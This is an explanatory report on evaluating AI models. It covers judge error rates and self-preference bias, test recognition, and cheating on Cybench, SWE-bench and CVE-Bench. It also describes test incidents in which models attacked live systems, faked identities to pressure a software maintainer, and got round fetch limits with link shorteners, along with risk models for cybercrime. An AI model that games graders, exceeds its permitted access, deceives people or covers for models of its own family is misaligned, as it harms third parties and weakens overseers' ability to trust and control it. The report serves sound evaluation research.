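| Judge flags them | 187 | 173 | 360 |
| Judge passes them | 47 | 5,593 | 5,640 |
| Total | 234 | 5,766 | 6,000 |

The judge is right about 97% of the good summaries, but nearly half of its flags are still false because good summaries are far more common than faulty ones.

To measure the judge's two error rates, engineers have to grade a small sample of summaries without seeing the judge's scores, then compare the two sets of results. A random sample gives a fair estimate of specificity, because most summaries are good, but a poor estimate of sensitivity. Two hundred random summaries would contain about eight bad ones, and if the judge caught six of those, its true sensitivity could lie anywhere from 35% to 97%. The engineers can make more bad summaries by deleting the initiating event from good ones, though the judge may catch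 such obvious omissions more easily than those that occur naturally.

Suppose the engineers grade 500 good summaries and 100 bad ones, and the judge is right about 485 of the good ones and 80 of the bad ones. At five minutes each, the grading takes 50 hours, a tenth of the time needed to grade everything. With 95% confidence, specificity is between about 95.1% and 98.3%, and that uncertainty alone means the true share of bad summaries could be anywhere from 1.5% to 5.5%. The uncertainty about sensitivity gives a much narrower range, from 3.6% to 4.4%. When faults are this rare, engineers with time to grade more summaries should spend most of it on good ones.

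The correction becomes unreliable when faults are rarer still. The utility's limit is one bad summary in 1,000. At that rate, this judge would flag about 185 of the 6,000 summaries, compared with 180 if every summary were perfect. Chance alone could easily move the count by 25 either way, so the formula might even give a negative share of bad summaries.

At that point the utility should stop correcting the judge's count and have people check every flag. Checking 185 flags takes about 15 hours instead of 500, and false alarms no longer affect the estimate. The engineers still have to allow for omissions the judge missed. If they confirm four and the judge's sensitivity is 80%, the best estimate is five.

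### Judges that favour their own family

Companies train their judge models on much the same material and by much the same methods as the models they sell. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that this similarity can bias a judge's scores. GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to score their own summaries above those of other models, even where people rated them equal. Models that were better at recognising their own writing tended to prefer it more strongly.

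That experiment used old models and tested judgments of writing quality, so it doesn't provide a figure for a safety audit in 2026. The problem is still serious for a government laboratory, which might use one company's model to test a rival's. Suppose two models each give bad answers 3.9% of the time, and the judge is a model from the same family as the first. It catches 80% of the bad answers from both, but wrongly flags 3% of the first model's good answers and 6% of the second's. In total, it flags 6.0% of the first model's answers and 8.9% of the second's. A regulator who compared these raw figures would conclude that the second model gave bad answers about 50% more often, when the two rates were the same.

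The evaluator can correct this bias like any other judge error, by having people grade a separate sample for each target model. Using one pair of error rates for all the targets would hide the bias. Graders should not know which company made the model they are grading. A second judge from another company also helps, because people can then concentrate on the transcripts where the two judges disagree. However, both judges may make the same mistakes.

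A judge could also favour models from its own family more deliberately. Anthropic has studied simulated cases in which models protected another model, tried to shape an evaluation or mislabelled transcripts. These simulations do not show that judges do this in ordinary audits, but they are a reason to give a judge some transcripts whose correct grades are already known, including some that show bad behaviour by models from its own family.

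A laboratory breaches confidentiality if it sends an unreleased model's answers over the internet to a rival developer's judge. It can avoid this by running an open-weight judge on its own machines, which also keeps the judge from changing halfway through a comparison. The open-weight judge may be weaker, but the laboratory can measure the difference.

### Targets that recognise a test

An auditor's invented control room may contain details that no real one would, such as operators who explain too much or an alarm log that is too neat. A target model with evaluation awareness can use those details to recognize the test. In 2025, researchers measured this ability by showing models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. The leading models told them apart much better than chance, but less well than people did. Developers and outside evaluators have since reported that some newer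 models often say they are being tested, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.6.

Recognising tests could have a large effect on a result. Suppose the target misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 scenarios, but recognises 400 of them as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its rate of misbehaviour is 3% overall but 5% in the scenarios it takes for real. An evaluator cannot just exclude the recognised tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

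The obvious response is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to make scenarios more realistic, and Dish goes further by using the target's real instructions and software. Outside evaluators can use Dish fully only if the developer or the buyer supplies those materials. The utility could supply its own. For an even more realistic test, it could have the model summarise live alarms without any operator relying on the summaries, which would look the same as real work because the input is real.

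Another response is to alter the model so that it behaves under test as it would in deployment. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when tested, then adjusted its internal activity to remove the difference. This method requires access to the model's weights. The adjustment might also change other behaviour, and AuditBench's honesty adjustment is a reason to take that risk seriously.

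Evaluation awareness can also mislead when a model mistakes a real setting for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A model that believes its surroundings are fake has an excuse for attacking them. Anthropic then edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the setting was real, and found that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Mistaking the setting for a test therefore explains only part of what the model did.

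### Targets that cheat

A model can also pass a test without doing what the test is supposed to measure. CAISI, under its former name, built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for such cases. In results published in late 2025, CAISI distinguished "solution contamination", where a model finds the answer somewhere it should not have been available, from "grader gaming", where a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

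| Test | Tasks | How models got credit | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: puzzles from hacking competitions | 40 | Looked up the answer online | GPT-5 three times, o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 498 | Read a newer version of the code, with the fault already repaired | o3 twice |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Wrote code that passed the checks but did not properly repair the fault | o4-mini on five tasks |
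| CVE-Bench: known security weaknesses | 15 | Produced the required effect on a server by another route | At least five models, on several tasks |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a carefully designed request that would trap a server in an endless loop. It sent an endless stream of random data instead, and the server stopped responding. The scorer checked only whether the server was down, so the model got full marks.

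Models rarely succeeded in cheating on most of the tests, but they tried much more often. Every model tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. Some edited the checks on SWE-bench, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the originals before grading. The models CAISI studied were from 2025 and earlier. More capable models are probably better at finding loopholes, and only the more recent and capable models in the study successfully looked up Cybench answers.

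False passes distort a score more when the test is small. Five among 498 tasks raise the score by one percentage point, but three among 15 raise it by 20. Cheating on a test of dangerous skills makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while cheating on a test of whether it can do a job makes it look more useful, which is worse for a buyer.

CAISI warns that checking a few transcripts by hand may miss rare events. For example, it reported five false passes by o4-mini in 498 SWE-bench transcripts. Someone who read 20 of those transcripts at random would have about a 19% chance of finding any of the five, whereas an AI can read all 498. After the AI's review, people confirmed each successful case that CAISI reported, so there should be few false alarms, but CAISI accepts that its tool may have missed some cases. It has not published the tool's sensitivity, so nobody can correct for the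 missed cases.

Reading transcripts can also reveal errors that make a model look less capable than it is. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests and found quality problems, including refusals and faults in tool use. If a model refuses a hacking task, or cannot open a file because the test software is broken, an automatic scorer records a failure. A regulator who reads that failure as a lack of skill will underestimate the risk.

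### Tests that do harm themselves

Several evaluations in 2026 had effects outside the test environment. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July test in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, a model took action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. The other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

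In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to accept the code, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but said that several cases came close to causing it.

The institute had contributed to the problem. It had switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access to see what the models could do at their best. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed. No one had set up monitoring for the test itself, and staff noticed the incident only because general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. The institute's neutrality and technical strength did not prevent the incident.

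Anthropic had similar trouble with its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the cases into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- it submitted a sensitive form on a real website;
- it got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
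- it used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetches web pages for it.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company nevertheless cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

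The search for such cases also tested AI examiners. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, also from tests with internet access, and found a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the four known break-ins again, but nothing else as serious.

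The first search missed some transcripts, so no judge ever graded them. Measuring a judge's sensitivity would not have exposed that error, because it covers only the transcripts the judge reads. An outside evaluator should therefore ask how the developer chose the transcripts as well as how it graded them. In the second search, a Claude model judged other Claude models, so a sample graded by people or by another company's model would make the result more convincing.

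Anthropic has since added live monitoring to its tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpectedly gotten onto the internet. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. UK AISI is also introducing live monitoring, along with finer controls on which parts of the internet a test can reach.

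Cutting off the internet prevents a model from attacking a stranger's server or looking up the answers. But it also makes evaluation awareness harder to remedy, because a model that normally has web access may notice its absence. A test without web access may also underestimate what an attacker could do. Evaluators can recover some of the realism by providing saved copies of websites and letting the model download software from a short list of places. Petri's simulated tools go further, since an email that the target sends reaches only the auditor, but the auditor has to invent a convincing reply. The utility can avoid most of this difficulty, because a model that summarises alarms does not need the internet in testing or in the control room.

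## Whether test results can be turned into an estimate of risk

A regulator who learns that a model can solve 30 of 40 hacking puzzles still doesn't know how much more crime to expect once the model is on sale. That also depends on who wants to break into computers, how often they try and what they damage when they succeed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, treats a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. It notes that the European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define these methods.

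Evaluators can already turn test results into estimates of risk, which help in comparing risks and deciding what to measure next. But the estimates are so uncertain that a regulator could base a decision on one only when it is far above or far below the acceptable limit.

### The chain from a score to a loss

The simplest estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

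In an invented example, 40 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, for a total of 200. Without AI, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. An evaluator tests a new model and estimates that it would raise the success rate to 8%. That would mean six more successes and $12 million more in expected losses each year. If the true increase could be from 1 to 8 percentage points, the added loss could be from $4 million to $32 million.

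| Increase in the chance of success | Added successes a year | Added loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (5% to 6%) | 2 | $4 million |
| 3 points (5% to 8%) | 6 | $12 million |
| 8 points (5% to 13%) | 16 | $32 million |

Small uncertainties about each step of an attack can produce a range this wide. Suppose an attack requires five steps and an attacker has a 55% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 8%. If the chance at each step could be between 57% and 66.5%, the overall chance could be between 6% and 13%, which is the whole range in the table.

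AI may also change the other quantities. If the model saves criminals so much time that they make 300 attempts instead of 200, the added loss is $28 million, not $12 million. A test of hacking skill would not show this increase in attempts. If safeguards stop half of the criminals from using the model, the $12 million falls to $6 million, so the calculation should also include an evaluator's results on safeguards.

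The same chain works for accidents. The electricity utility might have 300 alarm floods a year and a model that omits the initiating event from one summary in 1,000. If operators fail to notice one omission in ten, and each unnoticed omission costs $5 million, the expected loss is $150,000 a year. The utility can count its alarm floods and measure the other rates in tests and drills. Nobody can count criminals' attempts that way, so estimates of misuse risk are usually much less reliable.

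### What AI can contribute at each link

AI can help with every part of the chain, but more evidence is not always better evidence. Jackson and colleagues describe several of the limits in the last column.

| Link | What an AI can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | Propose combinations of attacker, target and method | It may miss a kind of attack that nobody has described |
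| How often they try | Search incident reports and court records for attempts | Many attempts go unreported, and records seldom note whether AI helped |
| Chance of success | Run tests, or stand in for a panel of experts | Tests are simpler than real attacks, and real defenders adapt |
| Damage | Collect losses from published cases | Sources differ widely on what an incident cost |

### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

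SaferAI, a non-profit group that studies AI risk, has tried to estimate every link in the chain for cybercrime. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), covered one link, the chance that an attacker succeeds in developing malicious software. The researchers took five tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and ranked them by how long the fastest human team had needed. Experts assumed that a given task was the hardest the attacker's AI could solve, then estimated the attacker's chance of success. Without AI, that chance was 25%. The researchers concluded that the models of early 2025 helped attackers slightly, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would help them meaningfully.

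Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they followed roughly the same procedure:

1. They estimated the yearly loss before attackers made much use of AI, from case studies, company data and police figures.
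2. They divided the attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.
3. Human or simulated experts estimated how AI at different levels of skill would change the chance of success at each step, the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage.
4. A computer drew one value for each quantity from an expert's range, multiplied them, and repeated this many times to produce a range of possible losses.

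With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four quantities was the main cause in every case, so a regulator who looked only at the chance of success would often miss part of the increase.

The largest increase was in phishing, where criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. That result is plausible, but the skill levels came from Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real software weaknesses), and neither tests how well a model deceives people, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. The phishing estimate is probably based more on the estimators' general knowledge of AI than on any test score.

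In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce expected losses. This was partly because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original data did, which removed rare but very large values. For example, if a quantity is usually 1 but has a 10% chance of being 20, its average is 2.9. Without the rare value, the average falls to 1, though the usual value is the same. A reader who saw only the final dollar figure might have concluded that AI makes large companies safer.

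The risk models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can use all of an AI's abilities despite its safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The figures for "current" AI are also out of date. They describe a model that solved 55% of Cybench, and AI models have since taken over a whole simulated company network without help.

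### Simulated experts compared with people

Human panels usually follow a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons and then revise. Three rounds typically take three to four months. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study, and nine accepted. A single scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used people for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

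According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), SaferAI first tested whether the simulated experts could tell hard tasks from easy ones and whether their estimates rose with difficulty. It also tested whether the estimates changed sensibly when attackers or defenders were stronger, and whether they followed the same trends as people's estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, later repeated both SaferAI studies with other models. Mario Fritz also co-authored the nine-scenario report, so the two teams are not fully independent.

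| Comparison | Typical difference |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and people, on probabilities | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and people, on numbers of attackers, attempts and damage | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| GPT-5.1 and the first human panel in the pilot study | 5.0 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and the same panel | 12.8 points, with higher estimates from the AI |
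| The pilot study's two human panels | 16.6 points |

The AI panels' probability estimates differed from people's no more than people's differed from one another. Errors in quantities are a more serious problem because they multiply. If a simulated panel is 6% too low on the chance of success and 50% too low on each of attackers, attempts and damage, its estimate of the loss is less than an eighth of the human one. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

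Simulated panels could agree with people and still be wrong, so Lorenz and Fritz also asked them to predict how often various AI agents succeed on three sets of hacking tasks, where the answers were known. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, much less than simple guesses based on the other agents' scores. But when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, the predictions were no better than noise on two of the three sets, so much of the accuracy came from recognising well-known models. An evaluator assessing an unreleased model can't rely on that recognition and would have to give the panel good test results instead.

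The simulated experts were also overconfident, with plausible ranges that contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Giving one model five personalities adds less variety than it appears to. In the ransomware study, estimates from personalities running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the personalities had read one another's reasons. Estimates from the same personality on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. An evaluator who wants a second opinion should therefore use a second company's model and report the first-round differences.

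Human experts made odd mistakes too. One gave an estimate only a third as high as the starting figure, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI skill. But people have the advantage of not being the kind of system under assessment. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when one language model estimates the danger of another, much as a judge model may share the faults of its target.

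### Checking documents against the law

An evaluator may also want an AI to read a developer's documents and find where they fall short of legal requirements. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests this for the EU's AI Act. It uses 120 excerpts of technical documentation written by a language model, each describing a fictional but plausible AI system. Legal experts marked whether each system violated particular articles of the Act, and how, and the benchmark measures whether other models reach the same verdicts.

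As with the grid-alarm classifier, a model could have a high agreement figure and still miss many violations. A regulator needs to know separately how many violations the model missed, how many it reported that did not exist, and how often it reached the right verdict but cited the wrong problem.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a newer challenge in which contestants' AI assistants answered questions about the Act. regenold GmbH paid for both the challenge and the research. Good results on such questions would not show that an assistant can notice when a vendor's 80-page document never mentions human oversight, which is a different skill.

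Even a perfect review of a developer's documents would provide only part of a risk estimate. It could show that the developer failed to describe its tests, but not that the developer described tests it never ran. A model can also meet every documentation requirement and still be dangerous if a criminal uses it.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk zones

Some evaluators place models in broad risk categories instead of estimating damage in dollars. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assigned 18 models to three zones. A green model is suitable for routine use with monitoring, a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red one should not be developed or released further until the risk has fallen. To set the boundaries, the laboratory considered where people would use a model, who might cause harm and which abilities would help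 them. These factors overlap with much of the chain, but the laboratory did not estimate the number of attempts or the amount of damage.

No model was in the red zone in July 2025. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it called for more detailed study of how harm might occur. Reporting an inconclusive test this way is sensible because a regulator can treat "not ruled out" differently from both "safe" and "dangerous".

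Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven risk areas and added 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its overview table lists the experiments but no longer gives a zone for each.

One of the new experiments shows how much interpretation a score needs. Liu and colleagues put a model in charge of a service on a group of computers, told it to keep the service running, and had another program repeatedly shut down copies of it. They recorded whether the model launched any new copy, and whether it set up a separate one beyond the program's reach. Mistral Small 3.1 launched a new copy in every run but never set up a separate one. Its self-replication score is therefore 100% or 0%, depending on which result the evaluator counts. The instructions also told the model to take "appropriate measures"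 to stay available, so a high score may reflect obedience and technical skill more than any tendency to escape control. All the models in this experiment came from the 2025 edition, so none of the 13 newer ones were tested.

Another result is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Liu and colleagues tested whether instructions hidden in web pages could mislead AI agents. They ran the test before and after the agents adopted a set of instructions that another agent had rewritten while using a forum for AI agents. The attacks' success rate fell from 3.33% to zero for one model and from 36.67% to 33.33% for another. Those percentages fit a test of 30 attacks, in which case only one fewer attack succeeded against each model, too small a difference to be reliable.

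### DualChem

Scale AI released the DualChem benchmark in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and Scale keeps them private so that developers cannot train models on them.

Scale tested about 30 models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67%. Their assessments of how serious a question was differed considerably from the experts'. When they identified a possible harmful use, they still answered in most cases. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

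These results bear mainly on two parts of a risk estimate, the chance of success and the safeguards, and are only loosely related to either. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers in a row and the user can't spot a wrong one. A model that is right half the time would supply all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that is right 67% of the time would do so about 18 times in 1,000. If the user can spot and correct errors, the gap between the models shrinks. The evaluator would also need to know how well the same user would do with textbooks and a search engine, because only the improvement over that baseline counts as the model's contribution.

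DualChem does not estimate how many people would try to cause harm or what damage they could do, which is the hardest part of estimating the risk. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That division of labour makes sense, because intelligence agencies know more than a testing company does about who might try to cause harm.

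### False precision and the value of a number

Critics of risk models object that multiplying several guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. Jackson and colleagues partly agree, warning that a more detailed model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Forecasters also can't check a forecast of an AI catastrophe against a long record of past ones, as insurers do with floods.

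A reader of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about a powerful model's impact, and suggested describing the model to experts and asking them what an attacker could do with it. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably its main limitation, and said it was adding simulated networks, transcripts and incident records. The reader's suggestion would avoid the doubtful step of inferring impact from benchmark scores, but would make the estimate harder to update when a new model appears.

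Defenders of explicit estimates reply that people can find and correct the errors in them. In Lorenz and Fritz's study, for example, the simulated panels estimated surprisingly low ransom payments. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two figures to get an average of $165,000 per victim, while the human experts had estimated the payment by those who paid. After the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. If both panels had only called the risk "moderate", nobody would have discovered that they were answering different questions.

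Forecasts of biological risk have also been open to correction. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that the experts did not expect those abilities before 2030, although some already existed. The experts' timing was badly wrong, but they had stated the condition for the higher figure, so readers could tell which figure was more relevant. Researchers can also test some links directly. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work.

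The reply is convincing only if the evaluator publishes the assumptions and someone later checks them, and it is more convincing for some decisions than for others. In the cybercrime illustration, the added loss was between $4 million and $32 million. Despite the uncertainty, the model would pass on that scenario if a regulator's limit were $100 million and fail if it were $1 million. A limit of $10 million falls within the estimated range, so the regulator would have to decide whether the developer must prove safety or the evaluator must prove danger. A pass would still cover only the attacks included in the risk model. Jackson and colleagues caution that estimates based on a few scenarios may be a lower bound on the total risk.

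Comparing options requires less accuracy than estimating the loss itself. Two risk models may give losses that differ by a factor of five and still both show that better safeguards would prevent more harm than faster incident reports. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and looking for results they have in common. In the illustration, uncertainty about the chance of success alone changes the estimate by $28 million, so the evaluator's next month would be better spent on realistic trials of attackers with and without the AI model than on a more exact figure for the cost of each attack.

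## Whether automated checks can show that a model is fit for a stated use

A buyer needs to know whether a model will do its job well, which an estimate of harm doesn't show. Automated checks can show this for narrow jobs in which software can mark answers right or wrong. For open-ended work, they can rule out weak models, but people still have to try the others on real tasks.

### How to build a fitness check

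Suppose a government office wants a model to check whether grant applications are complete. Each application must contain 20 items, such as a budget, a signed declaration and a tax number, and the model has to list any that are missing.

The office first writes down the use and its conditions. The model will read scanned applications of up to 80 pages, some of them handwritten, and a clerk will see its list before anyone writes to the applicant. The model won't judge whether a project deserves the money, so the office doesn't need to test that.

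Next, the office sets the required performance, such as getting all 20 items right on at least 95% of applications. It should measure its own clerks first, because if they manage only 90%, a 95% requirement could reject a model that does better than they do.

The tests then have to represent the use. They can come from last year's applications, since clerks have already recorded what was missing. If only 5% of applications are handwritten, a random sample of 400 would contain about 20 of those, too few to measure the model's accuracy on them reliably. The office could instead test 300 typed and 100 handwritten applications and weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose the model gets 98% of the typed ones right and 70% of the handwritten ones. The raw average is 91%, which fails, but the weighted average is 96.6%, which passes. The weighted figure is the better estimate for the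 office as a whole, but 30% of the people who apply by hand would still get a wrong list. The office could approve the model for typed applications only.

Sample size also matters. A model that gets 384 of 400 random applications right has scored 96%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 94% to 97.5%. The office would need more than 1,000 applications to show with 95% confidence that such a model meets the 95% requirement.

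Finally, the office repeats the check whenever the vendor updates the model, and compares the two versions case by case because a better total can hide new errors. If the number of correct applications rises from 384 to 388, the new version may have fixed 14 old errors and introduced 10 new ones that the clerks haven't learned to watch for.

### How averages mislead

Suppose the model is right about each of the 20 items in an application 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About a third of the applications would then contain at least one mistake, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy.

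| Correct at each step | Correct at all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Real errors are seldom independent. If all the mistakes were in the same 2% of applications, perhaps those with the worst scans, the model would get the other 98% entirely right. If no application had more than one mistake, it would get only 60% entirely right. The office therefore has to grade whole applications, because it can't calculate the share that are entirely right from the score for single items.

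An average can also hide inconsistency. Suppose two models both score 90% on 100 questions. Model A always gets the same 90 right, while model B has a 90% chance of getting any question right. An evaluator who asks each question once can't tell them apart. If the evaluator asks each question five times and requires all five answers to be correct, A still scores 90% but B scores about 59%. The buyer of A should find out what the ten missed questions have in common and avoid using the model for such work. The buyer of B could ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 99% of the time.

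An overall ranking can be a poor guide to a particular job too. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but it did worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. A factory that wants a model to read coloured warning lights might be better off with Qwen-3.8-Max, even though it ranks lower overall. Changing vendors doesn't always help, though. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, there were eight models in the test, and for 16% of the questions, none of them gave a correct answer in any of the three runs.

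### Whether the test measures the job

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to 445 language-model benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts reviewed the benchmarks and found a weakness in almost every one.

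| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions also covered disputed ideas, such as "harmlessness". The percentages are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. The review ends in 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better. Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that a published benchmark with a suitable name measures the right thing.

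Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well may still make mistakes with larger numbers. They also warn about the roughly one in five benchmarks that demand a strict output format, where a model gets no credit for a right answer in the wrong format. Whether that is unfair depends on the use. If the grant office's software can only read "yes" or "no", a model has to follow the format to be useful there.

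To check validity, the grant office should make sure its test covers all 20 items and includes the crooked scans and missing pages that clerks see every day. Clerks should then check a random sample of the model's lists during its first month of work. If the model made errors on 4% of applications in the test but clerks find errors on 12%, the test was easier than the job.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults on which CAISI found models gaming the checks, has other flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

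The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so the score alone doesn't show how good a model is. Suppose the checks reject every normal repair on 10% of the tasks. A model that hasn't memorised the repairs they accept can score at most about 90%, so one that scores 95% probably has. Near the top of such a test, a higher score may reflect more memorising rather than better programming.

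### Argonne's tests of research assistants

Skill at scientific research is much harder to test than a list of 20 items, because many research problems have no known answer. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Argonne National Laboratory developed for judging other developers' models as research assistants. The method divides research into seven tasks, from framing a question to writing the report, and combines four kinds of test because quick tests can't cover all seven.

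| Kind of test | What software or AI does | What people do | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Scores answers and writes many of the questions | Write other questions and check quality | Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 85% right in astronomy; GPT-4o got 87% right in climate science |
| Open response | Runs the model's code against prepared tests | Write the problems and grade written answers | o1-preview solved 7.7% of the coding problems; GPT-4o averaged 3.7 out of 5 for answers on making materials |
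| Laboratory-style experiment | Helps to record the work | Take a real problem through several models and grade each response | Models differed widely, and a newer one needed fewer prompts |
| Field-style experiment | Scores and summarises conversations | Use the model for their own work and rate it | Strong on knowledge and explanation, weaker on experimental design and critical judgement |

The scores are out of date, since the models are from early 2025 or before. What the tests revealed about automation is more durable.

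Writing multiple-choice questions is easy to automate. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 4,425 of them from 885 astronomy articles. Checking them is harder, and Madireddy (2025), in *Language Model Evaluation and Safety for Scientific Tasks*, calls manual checking the bottleneck. For a set covering five sciences, Madireddy's team tried using a judge model to rate the questions. A program trained on the judge model's ratings correctly predicted whether people would accept a question in 72% of cases. Human reviewers agreed with each other on only 61% of the questions that several people reviewed.

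This comparison makes the AI look better than it was. People accepted 254 of the 317 questions they assessed, so a program that accepted everything would have been right on about 80% of those questions. The low agreement between people also makes the answer key for the judge unreliable.

Small errors add up in SciCode, a coding test that divides 80 research problems into 338 parts. A model gets credit for a problem only if every part and the combined program work. Open-weight models solved some of the parts but no whole problem. Software can grade the answers because code either passes its tests or fails them.

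People had to grade the written answers. Seven specialists graded GPT-4o's answers about atomic layer deposition, a way of building up very thin films. The average score was 3.7 out of 5, but 36% of the questions received at least one below-average score, and the specialists found at least five made-up claims. A researcher about to run an expensive experiment would care more about the made-up claims than about the average.

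In August 2024, for one of the laboratory-style experiments, an expert asked several models to help work out how to save copies of an AI model during training without slowing it down. A solution had appeared in a paper a few months earlier. Perplexity Pro, which searches the web, found the paper and earned top grades on most steps. Claude 3 and Llama 3 405B made up references and failed the literature search.

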